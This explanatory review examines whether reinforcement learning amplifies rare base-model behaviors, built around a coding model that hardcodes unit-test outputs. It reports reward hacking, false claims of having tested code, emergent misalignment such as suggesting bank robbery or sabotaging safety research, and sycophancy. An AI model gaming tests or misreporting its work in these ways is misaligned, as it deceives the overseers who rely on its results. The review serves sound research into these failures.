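# Does reinforcement learning amplify rare behaviors of the pretrained model?

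## Base models, outcome reward and the dispute over where behavior comes from

A large language model is a neural network that computes what is likely to come next in a piece of text. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions or write working code. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The trained models often behave in ways their developers had not seen before. Some of these behaviors are welcome, such as rechecking a calculation, and some are not, such as writing code that passes the tests and does nothing else. Researchers disagree about where such behavior comes from. Reinforcement learning may have made common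 something the model already did rarely, or it may have done something quite different. The answer affects how well anyone can predict what a training run will produce.

### The base model and its rare outputs

Pretraining, the first stage, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the beginning of a document, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training algorithm then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) call a model with only this training a base model. They point out that good prediction takes more than knowing which words go together. For example, to continue a worked answer to "What is 347 × 28?", a network needs some grasp of long multiplication.

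Because it gives a probability to each next token, a base model also gives one to every complete output. If x is the prompt and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the output, then

P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) treats the model as a distribution over whole sequences, which later training reshapes. Any one long output has a tiny probability, so it is usually more useful to consider the probability of a behavior, meaning a class of outputs that share a recognizable feature, such as checking an answer before giving it. The base rate of a behavior is the total probability of all the outputs in that class, on a given kind of prompt and under stated sampling settings.

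Those settings can change how often a rare behavior appears, or prevent it entirely. To produce text, a program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and repeats. Usually it first adjusts the probabilities by raising each to the power 1/T, where T is a number called the temperature, and rescaling them to sum to one. Suppose one token has a probability of 99%, and a second token, which opens the way to a rare behavior, has the remaining 1%. At temperature 1 the rare token stays at 1%, at temperature 2 it rises to about 9%, and at 0.6 it falls to about 0.05%. Another common setting, top-p, keeps only the most likely tokens, as many as it takes for their probabilities to reach a chosen total. At temperature 1, a top-p of 0.95 excludes the rare token, so it can't be drawn at that point however many answers are sampled.

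Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, sampled base models and their trained counterparts at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. They left worked examples out of the prompts to avoid helping the base models, which often gave unformatted or nonsensical answers as a result. So a claim that a base model "never" does something is incomplete without the prompt, the temperature and the number of attempts.

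### Outcome reward, and how a model can earn it the wrong way

Post-training is everything developers do to the model after pretraining. It may include imitation, in which the model learns from example answers. Reinforcement learning requires no example answers, only a way to score what the model produces. An outcome reward scores only the final result. In Yue and colleagues' setting, a checking program returns 1 if the final answer to a mathematics problem is exactly right and 0 if it is not. For code, the reward depends on whether the model's code passes a set of unit tests, which are small automatic tests with known inputs and expected outputs. Clay and colleagues contrast such sparse rewards with dense ones, which give partial credit for intermediate steps.

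Outcome reward needs no human grader, so developers can apply it to millions of attempts. But the automated checker scores only the result, so an attempt that passes in an unintended way scores as well as one that solves the task as intended.

An output of that sort is a reward hack, meaning that it earns the reward without doing the intended task. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term for training in which models converge on unintended solutions that score highly. The term is commonly used more loosely. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) applies it to any cheating on a task, but cautions that a model under evaluation receives no reward for its score, so cheating there is at most evidence of what earlier training reinforced. Reward hacking can also be hard to delimit. On one programming task, METR often saw a model write code to read an answer file that did not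 exist, and counted this as reward hacking because it looked like a habit from training.

The rest of this discussion uses the example of a coding model that receives a description of a function and three tests the function must pass. The honest solution works for every input. The model can also special-case the tests, which means writing code that only recognizes the three test inputs and returns the expected outputs. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of what rewarding misbehavior does to models, grades coding answers by a rubric that counts such hardcoding as a hack. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, lists hard-coded solutions to automated tests among the ways current AI agents still cheat.

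Suppose that on one kind of prompt the model special-cases the tests in 1 of 100 attempts before reinforcement learning and in 60 of 100 afterwards. The base rate is then 1%, and the amplification factor, the rate after training divided by the base rate, is 60. Real rates vary enormously with the kind of prompt, so a single overall figure would hide large differences. METR found that an early version of OpenAI's o3 model cheated in 0.7% of runs across one large suite of tasks, but eventually cheated in every run of one task from another suite. METR tentatively explains the difference by noting that on the second suite the model could see the whole scoring function, which made it easier to bypass and may also have suggested the idea.

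### One training step

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for training with outcome reward. GRPO scores each attempt relative to other attempts at the same prompt. A training step goes as follows.

1. The model produces a group of N attempts at one prompt.
2. The checker gives each attempt i a reward rᵢ.
3. The algorithm computes each attempt's advantage, which in its simplest form is the reward minus the group's average: Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_N).
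4. The algorithm changes the weights so as to make the tokens of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those of attempts with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a prompt too hard for it to solve honestly. Seven attempts are honest and fail, and one special-cases the tests and passes. The average reward is 1/8, so the hack gets an advantage of +0.875 and each failure gets −0.125. The update pushes strongly toward the hack and weakly away from each honest failure. It applies the same advantage to every token of an attempt, so a pointless comment in the passing program gets as much credit as the line that special-cases the tests. The updated model generates the next group, and the small pushes can compound over many steps.

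On an easier prompt, the effect is smaller. If five real solutions and one hack pass while two attempts fail, the average reward is 0.75, and all six passing attempts, including the hack, get the same advantage of +0.25.

*DeepSeekMath* also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the group with the single winner, this would turn +0.875 into about +2.65 and −0.125 into about −0.38. The algorithm limits how much one update can gain from changing a token's probability, and it adds a penalty (the KL penalty) that grows as the model drifts from a reference copy. In the paper's experiments, a trained reward model scored 64 attempts per question in place of a simple checker. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, drop the division and the penalty but keep the subtraction of the group average.

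That subtraction has a consequence on which much of the later argument turns. If all eight attempts fail, the average is 0 and every advantage is 0. If all eight succeed, the average is 1 and every advantage is again 0. Either way the group teaches the model nothing about the task, however close one of the failures came to working. (A KL penalty, where there is one, can still pull the weights back toward the reference copy, but that has nothing to do with which attempts were better.)

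In the running example, a group of eight attempts has a 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8%, chance of containing at least one hack. If honest attempts at the prompt always fail, the other roughly 92% of groups provide no learning signal. *DeepSeekMath* uses groups of 64, which would raise the chance of at least one hack to about 47%.

Practitioners regularly run into silent groups. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of lessons from post-training, describes a run that wasted 156 training steps on a task so hard that every attempt failed. It recommends picking tasks at which the model already succeeds occasionally. In the methods that followed *DeepSeekMath*, silent groups also become more common as training goes well, because the model gets every attempt right on more prompts, leaving fewer prompts in each batch that contribute anything. *DAPO* (2025) keeps each batch full of usable groups by sampling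 extra prompts and discarding those on which the attempts all fail or all succeed. This doesn't help the model learn from a prompt on which it never succeeds.

### Measuring what a model can do in many attempts

The chance that a group of eight attempts contains at least one success is called pass@8. More generally, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Researchers also average pass@k over a set of problems to measure a model's coverage, which is the expected share of those problems that it solves within k attempts.

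In practice nobody knows p, and the obvious shortcut of estimating it from a batch of attempts and putting the estimate into the formula gives a biased answer. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, supplied a better method. Draw n attempts at a problem, with n at least as large as k, and count the number c that succeed. Then estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

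where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k attempts that contain no success. With four attempts, one success and k = 2, there are six possible pairs, three of which leave out the success, so the estimate is 0.5. The shortcut would give 1 − 0.75² ≈ 0.44, and it errs on the low side on average, because (1 − p)ᵏ is a curve and the overestimates and underestimates of p do not cancel.

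Chen and colleagues tested Codex, an early code-writing model, on 164 hand-written programming problems. It solved 28.8% of them with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. The best sampling temperature also depended on the number of attempts. For one of their smaller models, it was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred, because a higher temperature makes the attempts more varied, which helps when only one has to succeed.

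Pass@k can measure any behavior if an attempt counts as a success whenever it shows that behavior. If a base model special-cases tests in 1% of attempts, its pass@1 for special-casing is 1% and its pass@256 is about 92%. Someone who reads one output per prompt would probably conclude that the model does not special-case tests, even though reading 256 would almost certainly reveal it. Yue and colleagues used pass@k at large k to study what base models can already do, and their findings are central to the current dispute.

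### Three explanations of the same change

*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) describes earlier work as divided over what outcome reward changes in a model, and Marks and colleagues say it is very poorly understood how far post-training merely draws out what was already in the model. The competing explanations for how the coding model got from 1% to 60% fall into three broad views.

According to the selection view, which Marks and colleagues develop as the persona selection model, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them. On this view, the coding model special-cases more often because the rewarded outputs fit a character who cuts corners, and the model may also adopt that character's other habits.

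The amplification view is that the base model already had a low probability of special-casing, and that outcome reward raised this probability step by step until special-casing dominated.

The creation view holds that reinforcement learning builds strategies or dispositions that the base model did not have in any useful sense. The base model's occasional special-casing would then be at most a starting point for something new, such as a general procedure for finding out what a checker measures and satisfying only that.

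All three accounts are compatible with the claim, which Rogero calls almost tautologically true, that a model that hacks successfully during training becomes more inclined to hack. They differ on what the rewarded attempts were to begin with and what else changes when training reinforces them. These differences affect what a developer needs to check before and during an expensive training run. If amplification is the right account, sampling the base model many times on the training prompts and counting the hacks should give some warning. If the selection view is right, the developer would also have to ask what sort of character the rewarded outputs suggest and look for changes well outside coding. If training creates the behavior, finding no hacks in the base model's samples offers little reassurance, and the developer has to examine the model repeatedly during training.

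The best way to prevent a hack also depends on which view is right. Making the hack rarer before reinforcement learning begins is an obvious measure if its base rate determines whether the model learns it, but a poor one if training can assemble the hack from ordinary programming skill. Repairing the tests so that the hack no longer earns reward makes some sense under all three views. METR regards patching the scoring code as more robust than punishing the model for hacks that a monitor catches, which may simply favor hacks that the monitor misses. But METR also considers patching more difficult, and a developer can only patch a loophole that someone has found.

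## The selection view: training chooses a character the model already knew

A base model that continues a story has to predict what the characters would do. In an example from Marks and colleagues, Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself, and the story ends with David giving her a lukewarm reference. To write that ending, the model needs some representation of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. Marks and colleagues use the term "personas" for the characters a model can simulate in this way, which include real people, fictional characters and AI systems in the pretraining text.

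According to the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, post-training refines one persona, the Assistant, which is the character whose lines the model writes in a dialogue with a user. The Assistant's traits largely determine how the finished product behaves. A rudimentary Assistant exists even without post-training. If a prompt contains fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant, a base model will continue the next one in the same manner. Marks and colleagues do not claim that the idea is original. They distinguish the Assistant from the network that simulates it, as one would distinguish Hamlet from Shakespeare, and attribute human-like psychology only to the character.

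### Training as evidence about the speaker

To predict what training on an output y to a prompt x will do, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would say y in response to x. Training should make the Assistant more like that character. They also describe a stricter version of the idea, "fine-tuning = conditioning". Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, often on example answers, and the strict version treats each training episode as evidence about who is speaking. If c is a possible speaker, Bayes' rule gives

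P(c | x, y) = P(y | x, c) · P(c | x) / P(y | x).

A speaker who was more likely than average to produce y gains weight, and the others lose it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the coding model from the running example treats the author of its code as a careful programmer with probability 98% and as a corner-cutter with probability 2%. The careful programmer special-cases the tests in 0.4% of attempts and the corner-cutter in 30%, so the base rate is about 1%. A single special-cased answer raises the corner-cutter's probability from 2% to about 60%, and the rate of special-casing to about 18%. Suppose the corner-cutter also falsely claims to have tested the code in 20% of attempts, against 1% for the careful programmer. False claims would then rise from about 1.4% to about 12%, even though no training example contained one. A real training step moves a model far less, but many steps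 in the same direction could have a similar effect.

Reweighting the characters can't raise special-casing above 30%, the corner-cutter's own rate, because a weighted average can't exceed its largest component. A rate of 60% would require either a character in the pretrained model who special-cases at least that often, or training that changes the character as well as choosing it.

Marks and colleagues consider the strict version somewhat too strong for the evidence. In one of their tests, a user announces that a coin flip will decide whether the model solves a dice problem (heads) or writes a script for poisoning a city's water supply (tails). Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked to continue the user's message, wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many variants of the test, its base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Text prediction alone would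 not explain why the model favors the outcome the Assistant would prefer. Marks and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that the Assistant's traits leak into text attributed to other characters.

### Narrow training with broad effects

The best-known evidence for selection is emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behavior leads to bad behavior in unrelated contexts. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers containing code with security holes. The models then gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions unrelated to code. Neither training on secure code nor training on insecure code that the prompt presented as educational had this effect. The educational control is hard to explain if training only makes a certain kind of code more common. It makes more sense if the model also picks up on why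 someone would write such code.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same spread after training GPT-4o on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. They asked the trained models 44 questions designed to bring out malicious or unethical answers. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank.

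Most of this work trained models to imitate example answers, which contain much more information about the character that wrote them than the scores used in reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues therefore also trained OpenAI's o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. Misalignment also spread in many of these runs, and the model's written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona. Wang and colleagues think this suggests that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

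A version of o3-mini without safety training became substantially more misaligned under the same reinforcement learning. When Wang and colleagues trained two versions of GPT-4o by imitation, safety training made little difference. They suspect that the model's initial behavior matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own attempts. This explanation fits the amplification view at least as well as the selection view, since the amplification view holds that a behavior's base rate determines whether reward can reinforce it.

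### Asking for the bad behavior

If a bad answer does damage because of what it implies about the speaker, requesting that answer in the prompt should limit the damage. In inoculation prompting, which is based on this idea, the developer keeps the bad answers in the training data, adds an instruction asking for them, and removes the instruction after training. Marks and colleagues compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. In the invented example, if the prompt asked for code that passes only the listed tests, the careful programmer would write it about as readily as the corner-cutter, so the answer would hardly change the weight on either character.

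Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tried this on GPT-4.1. Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training on insecure code greatly reduced the broad misalignment that the training otherwise caused, though the models still wrote insecure code when the instruction was removed. The same instruction also reduced the misalignment caused by training on answers that expressed unpopular tastes in art and music, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Nothing in those answers was harmful, so the model can't simply have been extending a malicious behavior from one subject to another.

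But Tan and colleagues also give an explanation of inoculation that doesn't need characters. An instruction that already brings out the behavior makes the training answers less surprising, so training changes the model less in general. In their simplest experiment, they trained a model on correct answers to mathematics questions, with the answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" during training, the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. Inoculation therefore worked on a preference for Spanish, which barely counts as a character. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), a separate paper with the same main title, found in four settings that instructions that brought out the bad behavior more strongly before training also gave better protection. This result fits Tan and colleagues'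 explanation as well as it fits selection.

Inoculation does not always remove the misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with the same "malicious, evil" instruction and found that they still gave misaligned answers under various other system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation), some of them benign. A developer who tested such a model only with ordinary questions could easily miss this.

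### Looking for characters inside the network

Researchers have also looked for characters in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A sparse autoencoder breaks these activations down into features, each with a direction in the space of activations. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the text that activates it most. Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data and looked for features that became more active after training on bad answers. Of the 2.1 million features, they named the one that most strongly controlled misalignment "toxic persona". The pretraining passages that activated it most were mainly quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding this feature's direction to the activations of the original GPT-4o made its answers malicious, and subtracting it from the activations of the misaligned models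 suppressed their misalignment.

These interventions are better evidence than a correlation because they show that the feature affects behavior. They also fit with how easily the effect reverses. Wang and colleagues took a model trained on insecure code and trained it for 35 more small steps on correct health advice, after which only 0.5% of its answers remained misaligned. But the results are more complicated than the selection of a single villain, because different training sets produced different patterns of misbehavior, and none matched the pattern from any one feature. An autoencoder trained on pretraining text is also poorly suited to finding a feature that post-training created. Similarly, Marks and colleagues acknowledge that researchers will overestimate how much a model inherits if inherited features are easier to interpret than new ones.

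The Assistant also seems to have a predecessor in base models. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three post-trained models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer 240 questions in each. They subtracted the average activations over these roles from those of the default Assistant, which gave a direction pointing from role-play toward the Assistant. They then took this direction from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the activations of the matching base models as these completed phrases such as "My job is to". The base models then spoke more often as therapists and consultants, and less often about having a religious purpose. Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant mainly inherits from helpful human characters and acquires other associations, such as being an AI, in post-training. *Tracing Persona Vectors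 Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions for particular traits, taken from early in pretraining, still steer the model after post-training.

A recent experiment tests the connection without examining activations at all. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, instructed a small post-trained model to harbor a secret desire to harm the user but to act helpfully, and filtered out any answers that gave this away. He then measured how probable the remaining answers were for the base model under two descriptions of the speaker:

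Λ(x) = log P(x | description of a secretly harmful assistant) − log P(x | neutral description).

He summed Λ over 30 answers to distinguish the secretly harmful model from one without the instruction. The AUC was 0.94, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. GPT-4.1, shown the two candidate instructions and asked which had produced the answers, scored 0.48. So the base model's probabilities contain information about how such a character writes that asking a stronger model directly did not reveal. However, the character in this experiment came from an instruction, so the result provides little evidence about whether reward selects characters.

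### Rewarding good traits

If bad training can bring along a bad character, good training should also be able to bring along a good one. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (June 2026). They described fifteen traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, and generated difficult conversations in twelve domains to test them. They then replaced 5% of a standard reinforcement learning mixture with these conversations and rewarded answers that showed the traits. They trained a comparison model on the standard mixture alone, with the same amount of computation.

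The model trained on the traits did better on 44 of 53 evaluations not used in training, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, and the model did significantly worse on three evaluations. In a more demanding version, a model trained only on trait conversations about health did better on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. Its score for avoiding reward hacks on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400, though it had received no extra training on honest coding.

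Jagadeesh and colleagues tested some more mundane explanations. Training on the same conversations but rewarding general helpfulness did not significantly improve scores on any of the ten evaluations they examined. Trait training did increase refusals, from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat. But among questions that both models answered, the trait-trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations.

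This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can change behavior well outside the domain of its training, but weaker evidence that the changes come as a single character. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a common tendency toward honesty could link evaluations that look quite different, and an advocate of amplification could say that reward had made one broad behavior, honest reporting, more common everywhere. Scores on different alignment evaluations were also only weakly correlated across a range of OpenAI models (0.107 on average), though more strongly than chance would produce. The reward in this study also targeted the traits directly. A checker that only runs tests does not, so any character it selects would be a side effect.

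### A whole character or one behavior

The selection and amplification views overlap. Wang and colleagues write that fine-tuning can amplify a misaligned persona learned in pretraining. The views disagree largely about whether training makes a character or a behavior more common. If it makes a character more common, behaviors that never earned reward should change along with the rewarded one. Special-casing could go from 1% to 60% without making the model less honest about anything else if training makes only that behavior more common.

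So far, the evidence is mixed on whether training selects a whole character or amplifies a single behavior. Marks and colleagues report that teaching Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding problems and found no misaligned answers on their main evaluation, but more deception and sabotage of oversight. Their result suggests a smaller set of traits that plausibly go with cheating, rather than general malice. Tan and colleagues' inoculated models come closer to showing a single behavior amplified, since they still wrote insecure code with much less broad misalignment. But *Conditional misalignment* reports hidden misalignment, so it is risky to conclude from tests with one kind of prompt that only one behavior changed. A model may also show one character on coding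 tasks and another in conversation.

### What may weaken the selection view

How well selection explains a finished model depends on how much post-training adds, and Marks and colleagues cite evidence in both directions. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that language models struggle to learn new encryption schemes that are uncommon in pretraining text. Donoway and colleagues (2025) found that small pretrained models seemed to acquire abilities from scratch when fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles. Marks and colleagues also point out that reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behavior with no characters to draw on. For example, networks that started from random weights and saw no human games have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level.

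They expect language models to be different because reusing a character is usually the easiest way to fit the training. Post-training mostly rewards answers that some knowledgeable, helpful person could have given, and a model that can already simulate such a person has little need to develop another source of goals. The argument is weaker if developers train models in settings unlike anything in human text, such as running hundreds of factories from sensor readings. It may also weaken as developers do more reinforcement learning, which gives training more opportunity to build something new. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, and Marks and colleagues saw no sign that the persona selection model had become a worse guide to behavior. However, they describe this as an intuitive impression and think it plausible that the persona selection model will become much less useful.

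## The amplification view: how reward makes a rare behavior common

The selection view treats a rewarded answer as evidence about who is speaking. The amplification view uses only the base model's probabilities and a reward, without assuming a speaker, so it yields numerical predictions. In its strongest form, it holds that outcome reward changes how often the base model's outputs occur but adds no new ones. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) come close to this position. They argue that reinforcement learning cannot produce a correct output that has zero probability under the base model, but they say only that current methods may have the wider limit on real models.

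### The best trade between reward and distance from the base model

The simplest version of the argument asks what training would produce if it worked perfectly. For a given prompt, let π₀(y) be the base model's probability of output y, π(y) the trained model's probability, and r(y) the reward. With a KL penalty, training looks for the π that maximizes

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the trained model's outputs, and β sets how much a departure from the base model costs.

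At the best π, moving a little probability from one output to another can't improve the total. This means that r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) must have the same value for every output. Rearranging gives

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. The trained model is the base model with each output reweighted by the exponential of its reward, a form known as an exponential tilt.

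*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the result to work on control theory and reinforcement learning between 2005 and 2010, which language-model researchers largely rediscovered. The result doesn't depend on where the reward comes from. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the same formula for rewards from human preferences and from automatic checkers.

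Suppose β is 0.1 and a behavior with a base rate of 1 in 10,000 always earns a reward of 1, while everything else earns 0. The tilt multiplies the odds of the behavior by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The odds rise from 1:9,999 to about 2.2:1, which is a rate of about 69%. This rate is very sensitive to the penalty. At β = 0.2 it would be only about 1.5%, and at β = 0.05 it would exceed 99.99%.

Now suppose half of the other outputs also earn a reward of 1. The tilt multiplies their weight by 22,000 too, so the rare behavior's rate only doubles, from 0.01% to 0.02%.

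### Conditioning on success

In the second example, the penalty is weak. Wu and colleagues derive the limit for a reward of 0 or 1: as β approaches zero, failing outputs disappear and successful ones keep their relative probabilities. The trained model then behaves like the base model would if someone threw away every failed attempt, so training amounts to conditioning on success. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) generalizes this interpretation, treating the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

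If a behavior has base rate p and always succeeds, and everything else succeeds at rate q, its final share is

p / (p + q(1 − p)).

For a behavior that always succeeds, the amplification factor is one divided by the base model's overall success rate. Reward can make such a behavior a hundred times more common if the model succeeds in 1% of attempts, but only twice as common if it succeeds in half of them. A behavior that succeeds only some of the time is amplified less, in proportion to its own success rate.

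For the coding model to go from special-casing in 1% of attempts to 60%, honest attempts would have to pass only about 0.7% of the time. If they passed 20% of the time, special-casing would end up just under 5%. On this account, a hack should become much more common on hard prompts and barely increase on easy ones. Researchers can test this by comparing hack rates across tasks of different difficulty. The corner-cutting character special-cased in 30% of attempts, which limited how common the behavior could become. Conditioning on success has no such limit, and takes the behavior to 100% if nothing else succeeds.

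### Which traits grow

Most features of an output neither guarantee success nor rule it out. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when the tilt makes such a trait more common. For a trait with base rate p, they show that

change in rate = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's outputs with the trait and m₀ is the same average over those without it. The trait grows only if m₁ exceeds m₀. In other words, it has to be over-represented among the outputs that earn high rewards.

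For a pass-or-fail reward, this condition holds when outputs with the trait pass more often than outputs without it. The trait need not cause the success. Suppose 10% of a model's programs contain long comments, which have no effect on the tests. These programs pass 40% of the time and the rest pass 20% of the time, perhaps because the model writes long comments when it recognizes the problem. With a weak penalty, programs with long comments would rise to about 18% of the total.

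Graded rewards make the direction harder to predict. When the penalty is strong, the average reward determines whether a trait grows, but when it is weak, the exponential gives the few highest-scoring outputs much more influence. For example, suppose outputs with a trait score 3 in 1% of cases and 0 otherwise, while outputs without it always score 0.1. The trait shrinks under a strong penalty (β = 5) and grows under a weaker one (β = 1). Shapira and colleagues warn of this kind of reversal, in which a few extreme scores determine the result of strong optimization.

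They tested whether the condition for amplification holds for sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief. For each factual question in which the user suggests or insists on a mistake, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. They scored the answers with publicly available reward models, which are networks trained to predict human preferences. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score, which meets the condition. Training with such a reward could therefore make a model more sycophantic on some questions and less so on others.

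### Amplification without training

A developer can get a similar effect without changing the model. In best-of-n sampling, the model makes n attempts and a program returns the one with the highest reward. Shapira and colleagues show that this also reweights the base model's outputs, with each output's weight depending on the rank of its reward. This description is exact, unlike the exponential tilt, which describes training that has reached its optimum.

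With a pass-or-fail reward, if only the rare behavior succeeds, best-of-n returns it whenever it appears at least once, so its rate is its pass@n. Matching the 69% from the first example would take about 11,600 attempts per answer. If other outputs also succeed, best-of-n with ties broken at random can't raise the rate of an always-successful behavior above its share among successful attempts.

Best-of-n doesn't change the model's weights, so it can only select answers the model already produces. This makes it a rough forecast of what a reward would amplify. Shapira and colleagues tested the forecast by splitting their prompts according to whether agreement or correction earned the higher average reward. They measured those rewards on answers from a different model. As n increased, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where agreement had earned more and less sycophantic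 where correction had. The model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before. But the researchers made this comparison over all the prompts together, so it doesn't show that training follows the prediction prompt by prompt. The starting model was also instruction-tuned, not a base model.

### Why growth is slow and then sudden

The tilt describes where training would end up, but not how long it takes. To see how long, consider a model trained without a penalty that has only two options: a rare behavior, which always succeeds, and everything else, which always fails. The model has a single adjustable score z, and the probability of the rare behavior is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

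The plain policy gradient, the simplest reinforcement learning method, changes z in whatever direction increases p. On average it moves z at a rate proportional to p(1 − p), because it can only reinforce the behavior when the model happens to produce it. A given change in z then changes p by a further factor of p(1 − p), since a small probability responds weakly to a change in the score. Together,

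dp/dt = p²(1 − p)²,

where one unit of t is one unit of learning rate multiplied by steps. While p is small, its growth is proportional to its square, and the time needed to become common is about 1/p.

GRPO, in the version that divides each advantage by the spread of the group's rewards, is much faster. The spread is √(p(1 − p)), which is about 0.01 when p is 1 in 10,000, so dividing by it makes the push a hundred times stronger. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the resulting equation,

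dp/dt = (p(1 − p))^(3/2),

and its exact solution. The time is now about 2/√p. Starting from 1 in 10,000, the two methods reach the following rates after these amounts of training.

| Rate of the behavior | Plain policy gradient | Advantages divided by the spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9,005 units | 137 units |
| 1% | 9,909 units | 180 units |
| 10% | 10,004 units | 195 units |
| 50% | 10,017 units | 200 units |
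| 90% | 10,031 units | 205 units |

In both cases, the behavior's rate rises but stays low for almost all of the run. With the divided advantages, it takes 180 units to reach 1% and only another 25 to reach 90%. This happens because a higher rate produces more successes, which make the rate rise faster. Someone who read twenty outputs at regular intervals would probably miss the behavior for most of the run and then find it in most outputs. Clay and colleagues saw the same pattern on a small scale when they rewarded a model for producing a film quotation that it initially produced about 3.5% of the time. The model made no visible progress for about 40 steps and then learned the quotation.

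*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) explains the difference between the two methods by what each one maximizes. The plain policy gradient maximizes the success probability p, while GRPO approximately maximizes 2 arcsin √p, which rises much more steeply when p is near zero. A third method, which samples until it finds successes and then trains the model to imitate them, maximizes log p, which is even steeper there. In the two-option model, this method would need only about nine units to make the behavior common, but it would have to draw about 10,000 attempts to find the first success. On a single problem, all three methods have the same optimum, in which the model always succeeds. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer one, and the effect of the choice across many problems at once is hard to predict.

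The figure of 200 units is too optimistic for real training because it assumes that the algorithm uses the true spread. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), which proves the same arcsine result, notes that GRPO only estimates the spread from each group. When p is tiny, most groups contain no successes and give no learning signal. In a group with one success in N attempts, that success gets an advantage of √(N − 1), which is only about 8 for a group of 64, not 100. Putting this into Davis and Recht's formula for finite groups gives roughly 1,300 units, which is still far fewer than 10,000.

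### GRPO with the penalty restored

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, combines the two analyses by studying GRPO with a KL penalty. In his idealized version, each round of training tilts the reference model all the way to the optimum for the current advantages. If the model's current success rate is p, the odds of success in the next round are the reference model's odds multiplied by

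exp(1 / (β√(p(1 − p) + ε))),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Because rare successes have large advantages, the same β restrains GRPO much less than it restrains plain reward. If the process settles down, it does so at a success rate above the reference model's, provided that the reference model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

The success rate doesn't always converge. With β = 5 and a reference success rate of 0.1%, the formula gives a rate of about 35% after the first round. Success is then no longer rare, so the advantages shrink, and in the second round the penalty lowers the rate to about 0.15%. Mroueh finds fast convergence in most other cases.

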